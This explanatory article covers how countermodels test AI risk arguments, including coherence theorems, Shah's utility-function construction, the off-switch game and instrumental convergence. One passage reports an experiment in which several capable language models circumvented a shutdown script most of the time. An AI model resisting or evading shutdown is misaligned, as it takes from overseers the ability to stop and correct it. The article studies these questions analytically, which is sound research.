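# Countermodels to arguments about AI risk

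## What a countermodel is and what it can refute

A countermodel is a fully specified model in which every stated premise of an argument is true and its conclusion is false. Logicians and mathematicians build countermodels to show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use them too, because people in that field often argue from one property of an agent to another, such as from intelligence to consistency or from having a goal to seeking power.

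A short version of one such argument is a chain with three links:

1. Capable agents are coherent.
2. Coherent agents are goal-directed.
3. Goal-directed agents with wrong goals are dangerous.

If all three hold, capable agents with wrong goals are dangerous. An agent here is anything that chooses between courses of action, whether a person or a program. It is coherent if its choices are consistent enough that it does not defeat its own purposes, and goal-directed if its behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcomes in the world. People usually support the first link with a coherence argument, which starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. It will pay a little to swap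 its apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and more again to get the apple back, which leaves it with the fruit it started with and less money. The argument is that a capable agent would stop doing this.

The chain is logically valid. If all capable agents are coherent and all coherent agents are goal-directed, then all capable agents are goal-directed, whatever the words mean. The dispute is over the individual links. Each link rests on its own small argument, such as the one from "this agent is coherent" to "this agent is goal-directed", and a countermodel can test such an argument.

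### Validity and models

In logic, premises imply a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are all true. This is stricter than the everyday sense, in which "implies" often means little more than "suggests". An argument is valid if its premises imply its conclusion in the logical sense. A valid argument can have false premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it charges high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. The argument is valid even if the university charges nothing and the second premise is therefore false.

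An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true, and models give "every case" a precise meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* uses the example "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until someone specifies who "he" is and what "them" refers to. This added information is an interpretation, and an interpretation that makes a sentence true is a model of it. A countermodel to an argument is a model of all its premises in which the conclusion is false, and one countermodel is enough to show that the argument is invalid.

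The most famous countermodels come from geometry. For centuries mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other assumptions. Nineteenth-century geometers then found models in which the other assumptions hold and the postulate fails. These models showed that the postulate cannot be proved from the other assumptions, not that it is false, so anyone who wants to use it has to add it as an assumption. David Hilbert made the method systematic in an 1899 book.

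Hilbert reinterpreted the terms of geometry, letting "point" stand for a pair of real numbers. *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts the logician Gottlob Frege's objection that Hilbert had changed the subject, because facts about pairs of numbers had little to do with questions about points. Most countermodels in the AI debate avoid this objection because they keep the meanings of words fixed and vary the agent. But it can still apply to the term "goal-directed", which has no agreed definition. A critic and a defender who read the term differently can make claims that seem to conflict but are both true.

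Old logic textbooks contain a related warning. "There is a father, therefore there is a child" looks invalid if a logician writes "father" and "child" as two unconnected symbols, but it is a good argument because the meanings of the two words connect them. A defender of the AI chain may likewise reply to a countermodel that the missing step is already part of what "coherent" means. The defender then has to provide an analysis of "coherent" that shows this.

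### Preferences, utility and the four axioms

A model of an agent must specify what the agent does and what it prefers. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given time. A policy is a rule for what an agent does after every possible history. An outcome is whatever the agent has preferences over, which may be a final state of the world, a sequence of observations or a history.

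A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a risky option, decision theorists weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If an option L leads to outcome oₖ with probability pₖ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ · u(oₖ).

Utilities come from preferences over gambles. In the holiday example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set Cardiff's utility to 1 and Amsterdam's to 0. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The traveller doesn't need to have these numbers in mind. Likewise, an expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices can be described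 as maximising the expected utility of some utility function, whether or not it calculates anything.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a description exists. An agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities, fit some utility function in this way if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
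- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does so after someone mixes each of them with the same chance of a third option.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.

Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires several of these axioms. For instance, it is not obvious that a rational person must be able to rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people reach the age of sixty. For the AI chain, though, it matters more that the axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not what they are about. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) applies the same four axioms to probability distributions over histories, and the theorem holds there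 as it does for holidays. Utility functions over histories are so unrestricted that any policy maximises at least one of them.

### A choice between on and off

Take the claim "every utility maximiser resists shutdown". Suppose three agents with different utility functions each make a single choice between staying on and letting someone switch them off. Resisting has no downside and always works, and both outcomes are final states.

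| Agent | Utility of "on" | Utility of "off" | Choice that maximises utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers on | 1 | 0 | Stay on |
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Prefers off | 0 | 1 | Go off |

All three agents maximise utility and satisfy the four axioms, so all three are coherent. When offered lotteries over the two outcomes, the agent that prefers "on" takes the higher chance of "on", the agent that prefers "off" takes the higher chance of "off", and the indifferent agent accepts any lottery. Only the agent that prefers "on" must resist being switched off.

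The same distinction appears in a proved theorem. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) discusses Elliott Thornley's theorem about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it itself. Under Thornley's six assumptions, the agent will reliably keep the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause it to be pressed if it has the opposite preference.

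Building a countermodel takes five steps, and even this small example shows what can go wrong in each. The first is to state the claim and its quantifier. The agent that prefers off refutes "all utility maximisers resist shutdown", but not "some utility maximisers resist shutdown", which is true because the agent that prefers on resists. A claim about "most" utility maximisers is harder to assess because it requires a way of counting utility functions. One of the three agents in the table must resist, but that proportion depends on which agents were chosen. If both utilities are instead drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, half of all agents prefer on. Some quantifiers are looser still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states his thesis of instrumental convergence, that certain means such as survival serve most goals, "for a wide range of final goals", so no single agent can refute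 it.

The next step is to specify the model completely. The indifferent agent's utility function does not determine whether it resists, so the model is incomplete until someone adds a rule for breaking ties. The agent that prefers to be off needs no such rule, which makes it the cleaner countermodel.

The builder then checks that each premise holds in the model. The only premise here is that the agent maximises utility, and it holds because "off" earns 1 and "on" earns 0. Mistakes are easier to make when an argument has more premises. For example, an agent that dislikes the act of tampering with its button may well leave the button alone, but it is not a countermodel to Thornley's theorem, because one of his six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering.

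The builder then shows that the conclusion fails, in this case because the agent turns off. Finally, the builder names the missing premise, the assumption that the argument needs but does not state and that the countermodel violates. Here, the missing premise is that the agent prefers being on to being off. Adding it produces a repair, a restated claim that the countermodel no longer refutes: every utility maximiser that prefers staying on to being off resists shutdown.

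That repair holds for the three agents in the table, but it fails in a slightly richer model. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot is unsure how good its proposed action is, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected utility of 1, so the robot prefers it to being off. If the robot waits, and the human permits the good action and stops the bad one, the expected utility rises to 1.5. The robot maximises utility and would rather stay on, but it still lets the human decide whether to switch it off. The repaired argument therefore still needs the premise that a shutdown request carries no information about whether the agent ought to go on.

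The robot's deference depends on the assumption that the human judges well. With these numbers, waiting is worse than acting if the human errs in more than a quarter of cases of each kind. *The Off-Switch Game* proves its general result for a rational human, and under its analysis, a robot that expects human error should take steps to prevent it.

### Objections that resemble countermodels

People often reply to AI risk arguments in ways that resemble countermodels but work differently. The simplest is to deny a premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lays out Joe Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking in six premises: that powerful agentic systems will become possible and affordable by 2070, that there will be strong incentives to build them, that aligned ones will be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, that some misaligned systems will seek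 power over humans, that the problem will scale to the disempowerment of all humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who doubts that such systems will be possible by 2070 denies the first premise but may accept all the reasoning that follows. Similarly, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that capable agents are coherent: for a large class of utility functions, no tractable computation produces choices that comply with the coherence axioms. A reader can accept this and still think that any agent that did comply would be goal-directed.

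Thorstad challenges the inference from "power would help agents achieve many of their goals" to "agents will pursue power". He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. This example becomes a countermodel if we assign the money a utility of 1 and the robbery a utility of −10, and add them. The inference is missing the premise that nothing else the agent values outweighs the gain.

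Real-world counterexamples are observed cases, so the systems in them certainly exist, which need not be true of the agents in the table. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiment Thorstad describes, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, though only to 72% for Grok 4. GPT-5 under that instruction is a counterexample to "every capable system resists shutdown in every situation". It is not a countermodel to "every utility maximiser resists shutdown", because nobody knows GPT-5's utility function, if it has one, and so nobody can check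 the premise.

Thought experiments usually leave more unspecified. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in every living person to run its trials. This story is not yet a countermodel to "a system with a benevolent goal acts benevolently", because it does not specify whether the system gives any weight to consent or suffering. Thorstad put the case to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected the plan on moral grounds. That does not refute Russell, because the two cases differ on whether the system gives weight to consent and suffering. To turn the story into a countermodel, someone would have to write down a utility function that counts only the days until a cure, and describe a world in which inducing tumours in everyone is the fastest route to one.

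A parallel argument copies the form of the original and reaches an absurd conclusion. For example, a rock never makes a choice that defeats its own purposes, so it is coherent, and therefore it is goal-directed. This method works because a valid argument can never have true premises and a false conclusion, as logic notes from Lander University explain. One argument with true premises and a false conclusion therefore discredits every argument that depends on the same form alone. But the two sides may not agree that the arguments share a form. A defender will answer that a rock has no purposes to defeat, and the dispute shifts to whether that is true. The agent that prefers to be off avoids this dispute because it plainly has preferences and acts on them. It also shows which premise the original argument is missing.

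### Conclusions that survive a countermodel

A countermodel to an argument removes one reason for believing its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Every advanced AI system might resist shutdown, for example, perhaps because developers train such systems on tasks they cannot finish once they are off. The agent that prefers to be off has no bearing on this possibility, which depends on how the systems are trained.

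The premises may also make the conclusion likely without implying it, which logicians call inductive support. If every swan observed so far is white, that is some reason to expect the next one to be white, even though it could be black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one test of an inductive argument is whether the conclusion holds in the most normal circumstances in which the premises are true. A countermodel set in abnormal circumstances therefore barely weakens such an argument, even though it can refute the stronger claim that the premises imply the conclusion.

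AI Impacts defends the link between coherence and goal-directedness in this way, in an analysis written mainly by Katja Grace. Grace grants that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, but argues that agents which become more coherent will generally become more goal-directed, because they will tend to resemble their earlier selves with fewer internal conflicts. For example, an agent might be indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to acquire a desire to ride a dolphin. The argument applies only to agents that already have something like preferences, and Grace leaves the strength of the effect open. To answer her, a critic needs evidence about which kinds of agent training tends to produce. Another example of a coherent agent without goals would not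 be enough, because she already accepts that such agents are possible.

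## Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) replies to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who produced the best-known countermodel in this debate. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) concerns the middle step of the argument, from coherent to goal-directed.

The argument he opposes runs as follows. An agent with inconsistent preferences follows a dominated strategy, which means that some alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If humans could spot such a failure in a superintelligent agent, the agent could spot it too, and would correct it if that were worth the trouble. So a superintelligent agent will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and many people believe that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah accepts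 everything except the last step. His own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any policy maximises the expected utility of some utility function.
2. Some policies are not goal-directed.
3. Therefore an agent can be an expected utility maximiser without being goal-directed.

The claim about policies is mathematical, but the claim that some of them are not goal-directed rests on examples, because Shah uses "goal-directed" intuitively and gives no formal definition. He does not deny that AI systems will have goals. People may well choose to build systems with goals, but that is a claim about people and needs its own evidence. Richard Ngo reviewed the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and found Shah broadly correct, though he thought the issue was more complex than Shah had presented it.

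### The construction

Take any policy that settles on one action after each history. Shah's utility function gives the agent 1 for every step at which it does what the policy prescribes, and 0 for every other step:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The outcomes here are whole histories, and the utility of a history is the sum over its steps.

Suppose a machine presses one of two buttons, left or right, and then does so once more. Nothing else happens, so after the first step its history is just the button it pressed. Its policy is to press left and then right. A policy also has to cover histories that never come up, so let this one include pressing right again if the machine has somehow pressed right first. The machine can do four things:

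| First press | Second press | Utility at step 1 | Utility at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left | Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy presses left and then right, the only sequence that earns a total of 2. If a fault makes the machine press right first, it can still earn 1 by pressing right again, so the policy is also best from there.

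The proof for longer episodes is the same. An agent that follows the policy gets 1, the maximum, at every step, so it gets T over T steps. Any agent that departs from the policy gets less. This holds even if the observations are random, because the agent gets 1 for following the policy whatever it observes. If the episode never ends, even an agent that departs once gets an infinite total, so the proof needs a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The agent also satisfies the four axioms if we take its preferences over lotteries to be those that this utility function generates.

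A quicker way to prove that any policy maximises some utility function is to assign every history a utility of 0, which makes all policies equally good. Shah's function gives a stronger result because it makes one course of action strictly best.

Shah credits the construction to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), and thinks he had seen it elsewhere too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes training AI systems on a reward function learned from human feedback, and uses the construction to show that a suitable reward function exists. The function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H, the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. As long as H isn't empty, an agent that gets the most reward possible will behave as intended. The paper adds that this does not settle whether a reward model could represent such a function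 or learn it from a reasonable amount of data, or whether training would produce an agent that maximises it.

Leike and colleagues use this mathematics hopefully, to show that a reward function can pick out good behaviour. Shah uses it to support a sceptical argument, since a reward function can pick out any other behaviour too.

### When an agent can end the episode

In a comment, a co-author of the reward-modelling paper pointed out a gap in Shah's version of the proof. It compares totals over the same number of steps, but some actions end an episode early.

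Suppose an episode lasts at most three steps, and at each step the agent can stay or quit. The policy is to quit at step 1. If the agent is somehow still there at step 2, the policy is to stay, and at step 3 it is to quit. Shah's function then gives these totals:

- Quit at step 1: 1.
- Stay at step 1, then follow the policy: 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

The policy is therefore not optimal. An agent that maximised this utility function would break the policy once to collect utility for following it later. This flaw matters in a debate about shutdown because the function was meant to describe an agent that shuts down at once, but instead rewards it for staying on.

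Shah replied that he had been assuming an episode without end, in which no action can cut the total short. The commenter's repair covers both cases, and it is close to what the earlier paper had done. The agent gets nothing more once it has departed from the policy. In its simplest form, a complete history has a utility of 1 if every action in it matches the policy, and 0 otherwise:

- Quit at step 1: the only action matches, so the utility is 1.
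- Stay at step 1: the first action does not match, so the utility is 0 whatever follows.

Quitting is now best, and the length of the episode no longer matters. In the button example, left and then right is worth 1 and the other three sequences are worth 0. More generally, an agent that follows the policy is certain to get the highest possible utility, 1, and an agent with any chance of departing from the policy has an expected utility below 1.

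The repair has a small drawback. Once the machine has pressed right by mistake, every continuation is worth 0, so the function doesn't favour pressing right again, although the policy requires it. We can cover such cases by going back to step-by-step utilities and shrinking them, so that following the policy is worth 1 at step 1, 1/3 at step 2, 1/9 at step 3 and so on. The later steps together are then worth at most half as much as the current one. In the quitting example, the agent gets 1 for quitting at once and only 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9 for staying, so it quits.

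### Policies that randomise

Some policies choose at random. Suppose the machine presses left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, this policy has an expected utility of 0.9, while always pressing left has an expected utility of 1. No choice of utilities makes the random policy the only optimal one, because expected utility is an average, and an average is never higher than the largest number that goes into it. A maximiser can therefore randomise only between actions that are equally good.

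The randomising policy still maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to both buttons, but always pressing left or always pressing right maximises that function too. The same holds for the set H of Leike and colleagues. If H contains both the histories with left and those with right, the reward keeps the agent inside H but does not make it press left nine times out of ten.

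The construction still works if the agent gets its randomness from a source it observes, such as a ten-sided die, because the policy is then a fixed rule, "press right on a ten and left on anything else". So every policy maximises some utility function, but the stronger claim that every policy is the *only* way to maximise some utility function holds only for policies that don't randomise.

### Agents that maximise utility and have no goals

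The other half of Shah's argument needs agents that nobody would call goal-directed. He gives three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent whose policy was set in advance by picking a random action for every history. Because that last policy is fixed, the difficulty with randomising does not arise.

All three maximise a utility function of the kind given above, and there is no obvious way to exploit them. Exploiting an agent means leaving it worse off by its own standards, and it is hard to say what would count as worse off for a robot that only twitches.

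Shah's robot doesn't try to protect its ability to twitch, because it is just a random number generator wired to some motors and calculates nothing. If it breaks down on Tuesday, its behaviour fits a utility function that gives 1 to breaking down on Tuesday. Shah agrees that a superintelligent agent would be a threat if it tried to maximise the amount of twitching it did over its lifetime, since it would seize resources to keep itself in working order. But even an agent that cared about twitching need not plan ahead. With the shrinking weights of 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on, one twitch now is worth more than all later twitches combined, so the agent never stops twitching to arrange for more.

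Critics also object that these agents are not intelligent, whereas the argument about AI risk concerns superintelligent ones. Shah answers that an agent could know how the world will develop, and how to change it, without ever acting on that knowledge. For example, the twitching robot might contain an excellent model of the world that isn't connected to its motors. If someone replies that intelligence includes the pursuit of goals, then intelligent systems have goals by definition, and the open question is whether people need to build systems that are intelligent in that sense, or could build something equally useful without goals.

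Another objection is that nobody would ever build such a thing. Shah fully agrees, but he notes that this is an empirical fact about the people or processes that make agents, and that the original argument left it out. Physical limits also exclude some of these agents. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, the number of histories quadruples each time, so after about 133 steps a table with one random action per history would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. This rules out the random-table agent for any long episode, but not the twitching robot, which needs hardly any memory.

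The construction also applies to things that aren't agents. Ronny Fernandez points out in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the effects it actually has and 0 to any others. A rock, for example, maximises such a function by lying still. Fernandez agrees with Shah's conclusion, but thinks that an agent's behaviour will look goal-directed whenever it is actually a good idea to model the agent as a utility maximiser.

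Shah makes a similar distinction. If engineers write a utility function into a system and the system calculates which action maximises it, he expects goal-directed behaviour most of the time. A function someone wrote down must be fairly simple, and simple utility functions tend to specify a goal. The functions in his construction, however, only record what the policy does.

### What the axioms rule out

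The fruit trader of the previous section, whose preferences run in a circle, breaks transitivity only under some choices of what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are final states, it does break transitivity, because it has paid to get back its own apple. If outcomes are whole histories, the same trades can maximise a utility function. Suppose the trader gets 1 for holding a quince after the first round, 1 for a pear after the second and 1 for an apple after the third, and loses 0.01 for the penny it pays at each trade. Trading all the way round is then worth 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout is worth 1. No other sequence does better, since missing any of the three fruits loses 1 and saves at most 0.03.

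To violate transitivity, an agent must prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so each option must appear in two comparisons. But an agent lives through only one history, and the histories it passes over at each step never become available again. An observer can therefore always rank the history that happened above those the agent could have had instead, and this ranking contains no cycle.

Transitivity still forbids some patterns of preference between histories, but the agent's behaviour can't reveal them. An engineer can test a computer program further by running copies of it from the same starting point and offering one copy A or B, another B or C, and another C or A. If the copies choose in a circle, no ranking of A, B and C fits all three choices. But a program that sees which options are on offer has a different history in each run, so "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" are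 different outcomes. To show that the program is inconsistent, the engineer has to assume that this difference doesn't affect the program's preferences.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does have a different kind of content, in that it gives a compact description of an agent's choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a full list of someone's choices between them has 45 entries. If the preferences are complete and transitive, a single ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. Ten outcomes also make infinitely many lotteries, so no list could cover the choices between those. The theorem shows that if an agent satisfies the four axioms, ten numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to work out which of any two lotteries it will choose.

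The axioms put no limits on the numbers an agent assigns to outcomes, and its dangerousness depends almost entirely on those numbers. An agent can rank a future without humans above or below one in which they flourish without breaking an axiom. A world without chance, in which a superintelligent AI predicts everything perfectly, illustrates how little the axioms contribute. That AI would be no safer than one in our world, but the axioms about lotteries would not apply, so anyone who wanted to derive the danger from the theorem would have to derive it from little more than transitivity.

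Shah grants that the theorem rules out more behaviour when outcomes are snapshots of the world at a single time. Defenders of the coherence argument usually have something like this in mind, and they reply that a capable agent's preferences will be about results in the world. Shah considers this an extra premise and sees no reason to assume it.

### Slightly wrong utility functions

A common argument for worrying about AI is that a superintelligent system will look like an expected utility maximiser, and if its utility function is even slightly wrong, the result could be a catastrophe. Shah's first objection is that all behaviour maximises some utility function, so the argument would imply that every kind of behaviour, even twitching, is likely to cause a catastrophe.

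He also gives a countermodel for the part about small errors, using a utility function that gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest. If its designers mistakenly give 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong, but the worst harm the error can cause is a stubbed toe.

This refutes the claim that every slight error is catastrophic, but most people who worry about this say only that a slight error *could* be. They can point to a function whose only wrong entry gives a 1 to a history in which everyone dies. A maximiser of that function would be indifferent between that history and the acceptable ones. We can therefore infer very little from the number of wrong entries about how much damage they would do.

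The people who raise this worry usually have a different kind of error in mind. They imagine a system that has learned most of what humans value but has missed something general, for instance that people want their experiences to reflect reality. Such a system might give everyone a pleasant illusion. An error like that changes the value of an enormous number of histories at once, and it can only occur in a utility function organised around general features of the world. Shah thinks that such functions are a very special subset, and that they all lead to goal-directed behaviour. He would restate the claim as "a slightly incorrect goal can lead to catastrophe". This version may well be true, but coherence alone does not show that an AI system will have a goal.

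He makes the same complaint about the standard case for instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early paper on the subject, starts with systems that have goals and try to accomplish them, then argues that they will come to maximise a utility function and protect it from change. This doesn't show that a system that maximises utility has goals. Whether utility functions over histories favour power-seeking for other reasons is a separate question.

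### The older problem of individuating outcomes

Philosophers had run into the same difficulty with human choices. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences form a circle. But Maurice has an explanation, which is that he would feel like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home. For him there are two ways of staying at home, and his ranking from best to worst is:

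home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

Maurice's preferences no longer form a circle. He treats as different outcomes what other people would treat as one, which philosophers call individuating options finely.

Maurice's reason is understandable, but the method works equally well without one. If every option is labelled with the alternative it was offered against, the three choices involve six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice, so they can't form a circle. Shah's function U(h, a) does the same by labelling each action with the history in which the agent takes it. James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) discusses the worry that distinguishing options this finely will trivialise the axioms. Dreier observes that two options met on different occasions always differ in some way, if only in timing, so nobody's behaviour can ever show that their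 preferences are intransitive.

Maurice's new ranking also implies preferences that he could never act on. He must prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, because the first ranks above Rome and the second below it. But nobody can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home becomes "home instead of mountaineering". Dreier calls such preferences impractical. Transitivity constrains Maurice's preferences only if these impractical ones count.

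Broome suggested two ways to limit how finely people may divide their options, and Mamou sets out both. Under the first, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the fear of looking cowardly is not a good enough reason, Maurice's two ways of staying at home are a single outcome, and his preferences are circular again. Under the second, Maurice may list them separately, but rationality requires him to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. He breaks that requirement by ranking one at the top and the other at the bottom.

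Either limit makes transitivity a real constraint again, but each has a drawback. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) challenges the view, named after David Hume, that people may prefer anything to anything as long as their preferences are consistent. Someone who holds this view can't accept that a preference between two ways of staying at home is irrational in itself. But without such a limit, consistency permits every pattern of choice. Broome concludes that a follower of Hume must either accept that rationality places no limits on what people choose or give up the view.

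Dreier wanted to rescue the moderate view with a milder test. Maurice is rational if he really cares about what he is turning down, and he can show it by asking himself whether he would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, if such a choice were possible. If he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, he is irrational. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but she gets homesick in Rome when she knows that she could have stayed at home, so for her Rome comes in two versions. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home, however staying at home is described, so she fails the test, although her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that decision theory starts from a given description of the options and provides no way to judge whether that description is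 legitimate, which would require a separate theory of what is relevant to the agent.

A defender of the coherence argument could rule out Shah's utility functions by adopting Broome's limit and saying that no agent has a good reason to prefer one history to another merely because it matches a policy. But this would change the argument, which started from the modest idea that a capable agent will not make itself worse off by its own standards. The trader who enjoys going round in circles is not worse off by that measure, and neither is an agent that likes to twitch on schedule. A superintelligent agent could keep such tastes without losing anything, even if Broome could show that they were irrational.

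## The missing premise that agents care about outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a popular explanation of why a capable agent should not make itself worse off by its own standards. Yudkowsky was among the first to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Shah linked to his work as the best statement of the view that Shah was arguing against. Readers still disagree about whether Shah's twitching robot refutes Yudkowsky. The robot refutes him if he meant to show that coherent agents must have goals, but it is irrelevant if he assumed that the agent has goals and was only working out how it must pursue them.

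In this section, an outcome is a state of the world at some time after the agent acts, so an agent that cares about outcomes cares about what its actions lead to. Histories don't count as outcomes, because they include the actions themselves.

### Yudkowsky's examples

Yudkowsky starts with circular preferences like the fruit trader's. Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a cent to swap a slice of mushroom for pineapple, accept free swaps to onion and then back to mushroom, and end up a cent poorer with the slice they started with. Any of the six possible rankings of the toppings would have prevented the loss, so the example doesn't show which topping anyone should like. Yudkowsky notes that it does assume the person would rather have more money than less.

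The hospital example states the goal openly. Robert, an administrator, has $100 million to spend and a long list of options, including these:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver transplant for a five-year-old | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |

Yudkowsky supposes that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and does not care about money. If Robert paid for the transplant and turned down the dialysis machine, he would be saving one life for $1 million after refusing to save three for $100,000. If he avoids all such mistakes, he will act as though he had put a price on a life, even if he has no such number in mind. For example, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse every option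 that costs more. (Very large options complicate this rule, because Robert may be unable to afford one even if its cost per life is low.)

A consistent price follows from the goal of saving lives, but Yudkowsky says he has not proved that Robert must have this goal. Robert might think that one ten-year-old's life is worth five seventy-year-olds' lives, and then the total number of lives saved would not measure what he wants.

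To cover such cases, Yudkowsky considers an agent who wants several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. The argument assumes that apples are worth something to Alice, but it doesn't need to assume how much she values them compared with oranges.

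At one point the essay considers a preference that is not about results. In an adapted version of a well-known psychology experiment, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, no utility function fits both choices:

- The first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 · u($5m).
- The second requires 0.45 · u($5m) > 0.5 · u($1m), which means 0.9 · u($5m) > u($1m).

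Yudkowsky describes a game in which such a person pays a cent to switch gambles before a coin toss and another cent to switch back after it. One objection is that the person may value the feeling of certainty. He answers that this may simply be a fact about them, although it does not fit the theory. He adds that it would be unwise to put the feeling first when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake, which is advice for people who already care about dollars and lives.

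### Whether Yudkowsky claimed that coherence implies goals

These examples favour the modest reading, on which an agent must act as an expected utility maximiser if it has goals. The essay likewise concludes that, in general, if we can view an agent as doing as well as possible at something, we can view it as giving consistent weights to the things it is trying to get. Its further reading includes a companion page, Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, which treats choosing actions for their consequences as a separate property. According to that page, reasoning about instrumental convergence generally relies on an agent having this property or something close to it. Yudkowsky also allowed elsewhere that a powerful AI might not be optimised enough to look coherent.

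The evidence for the stronger reading comes mostly from what he says about machines. He writes that if humans cannot see a powerful AI "shooting itself in the foot", its preferences must look consistent to them. He does not say there what the AI wants. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that if an AI may have preferences over whole histories, nobody watching it could ever tell that it was defeating its own purposes, because it might have wanted exactly the history they saw. Byrnes concluded that the passage either relies on an unstated assumption about the AI's preferences or is wrong.

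A reader who defended Yudkowsky replied that we usually do know roughly what an agent wants. We know what people want from introspection and from what they tell us. We can infer what an advanced AI wants because it is useful for certain tasks and gets past a wide range of obstacles. In this reader's view, the coherence arguments apply only once we know this. The reader agreed that the essay leaves these steps out, and admitted to having once thought that it proved more about AI risk than it does.

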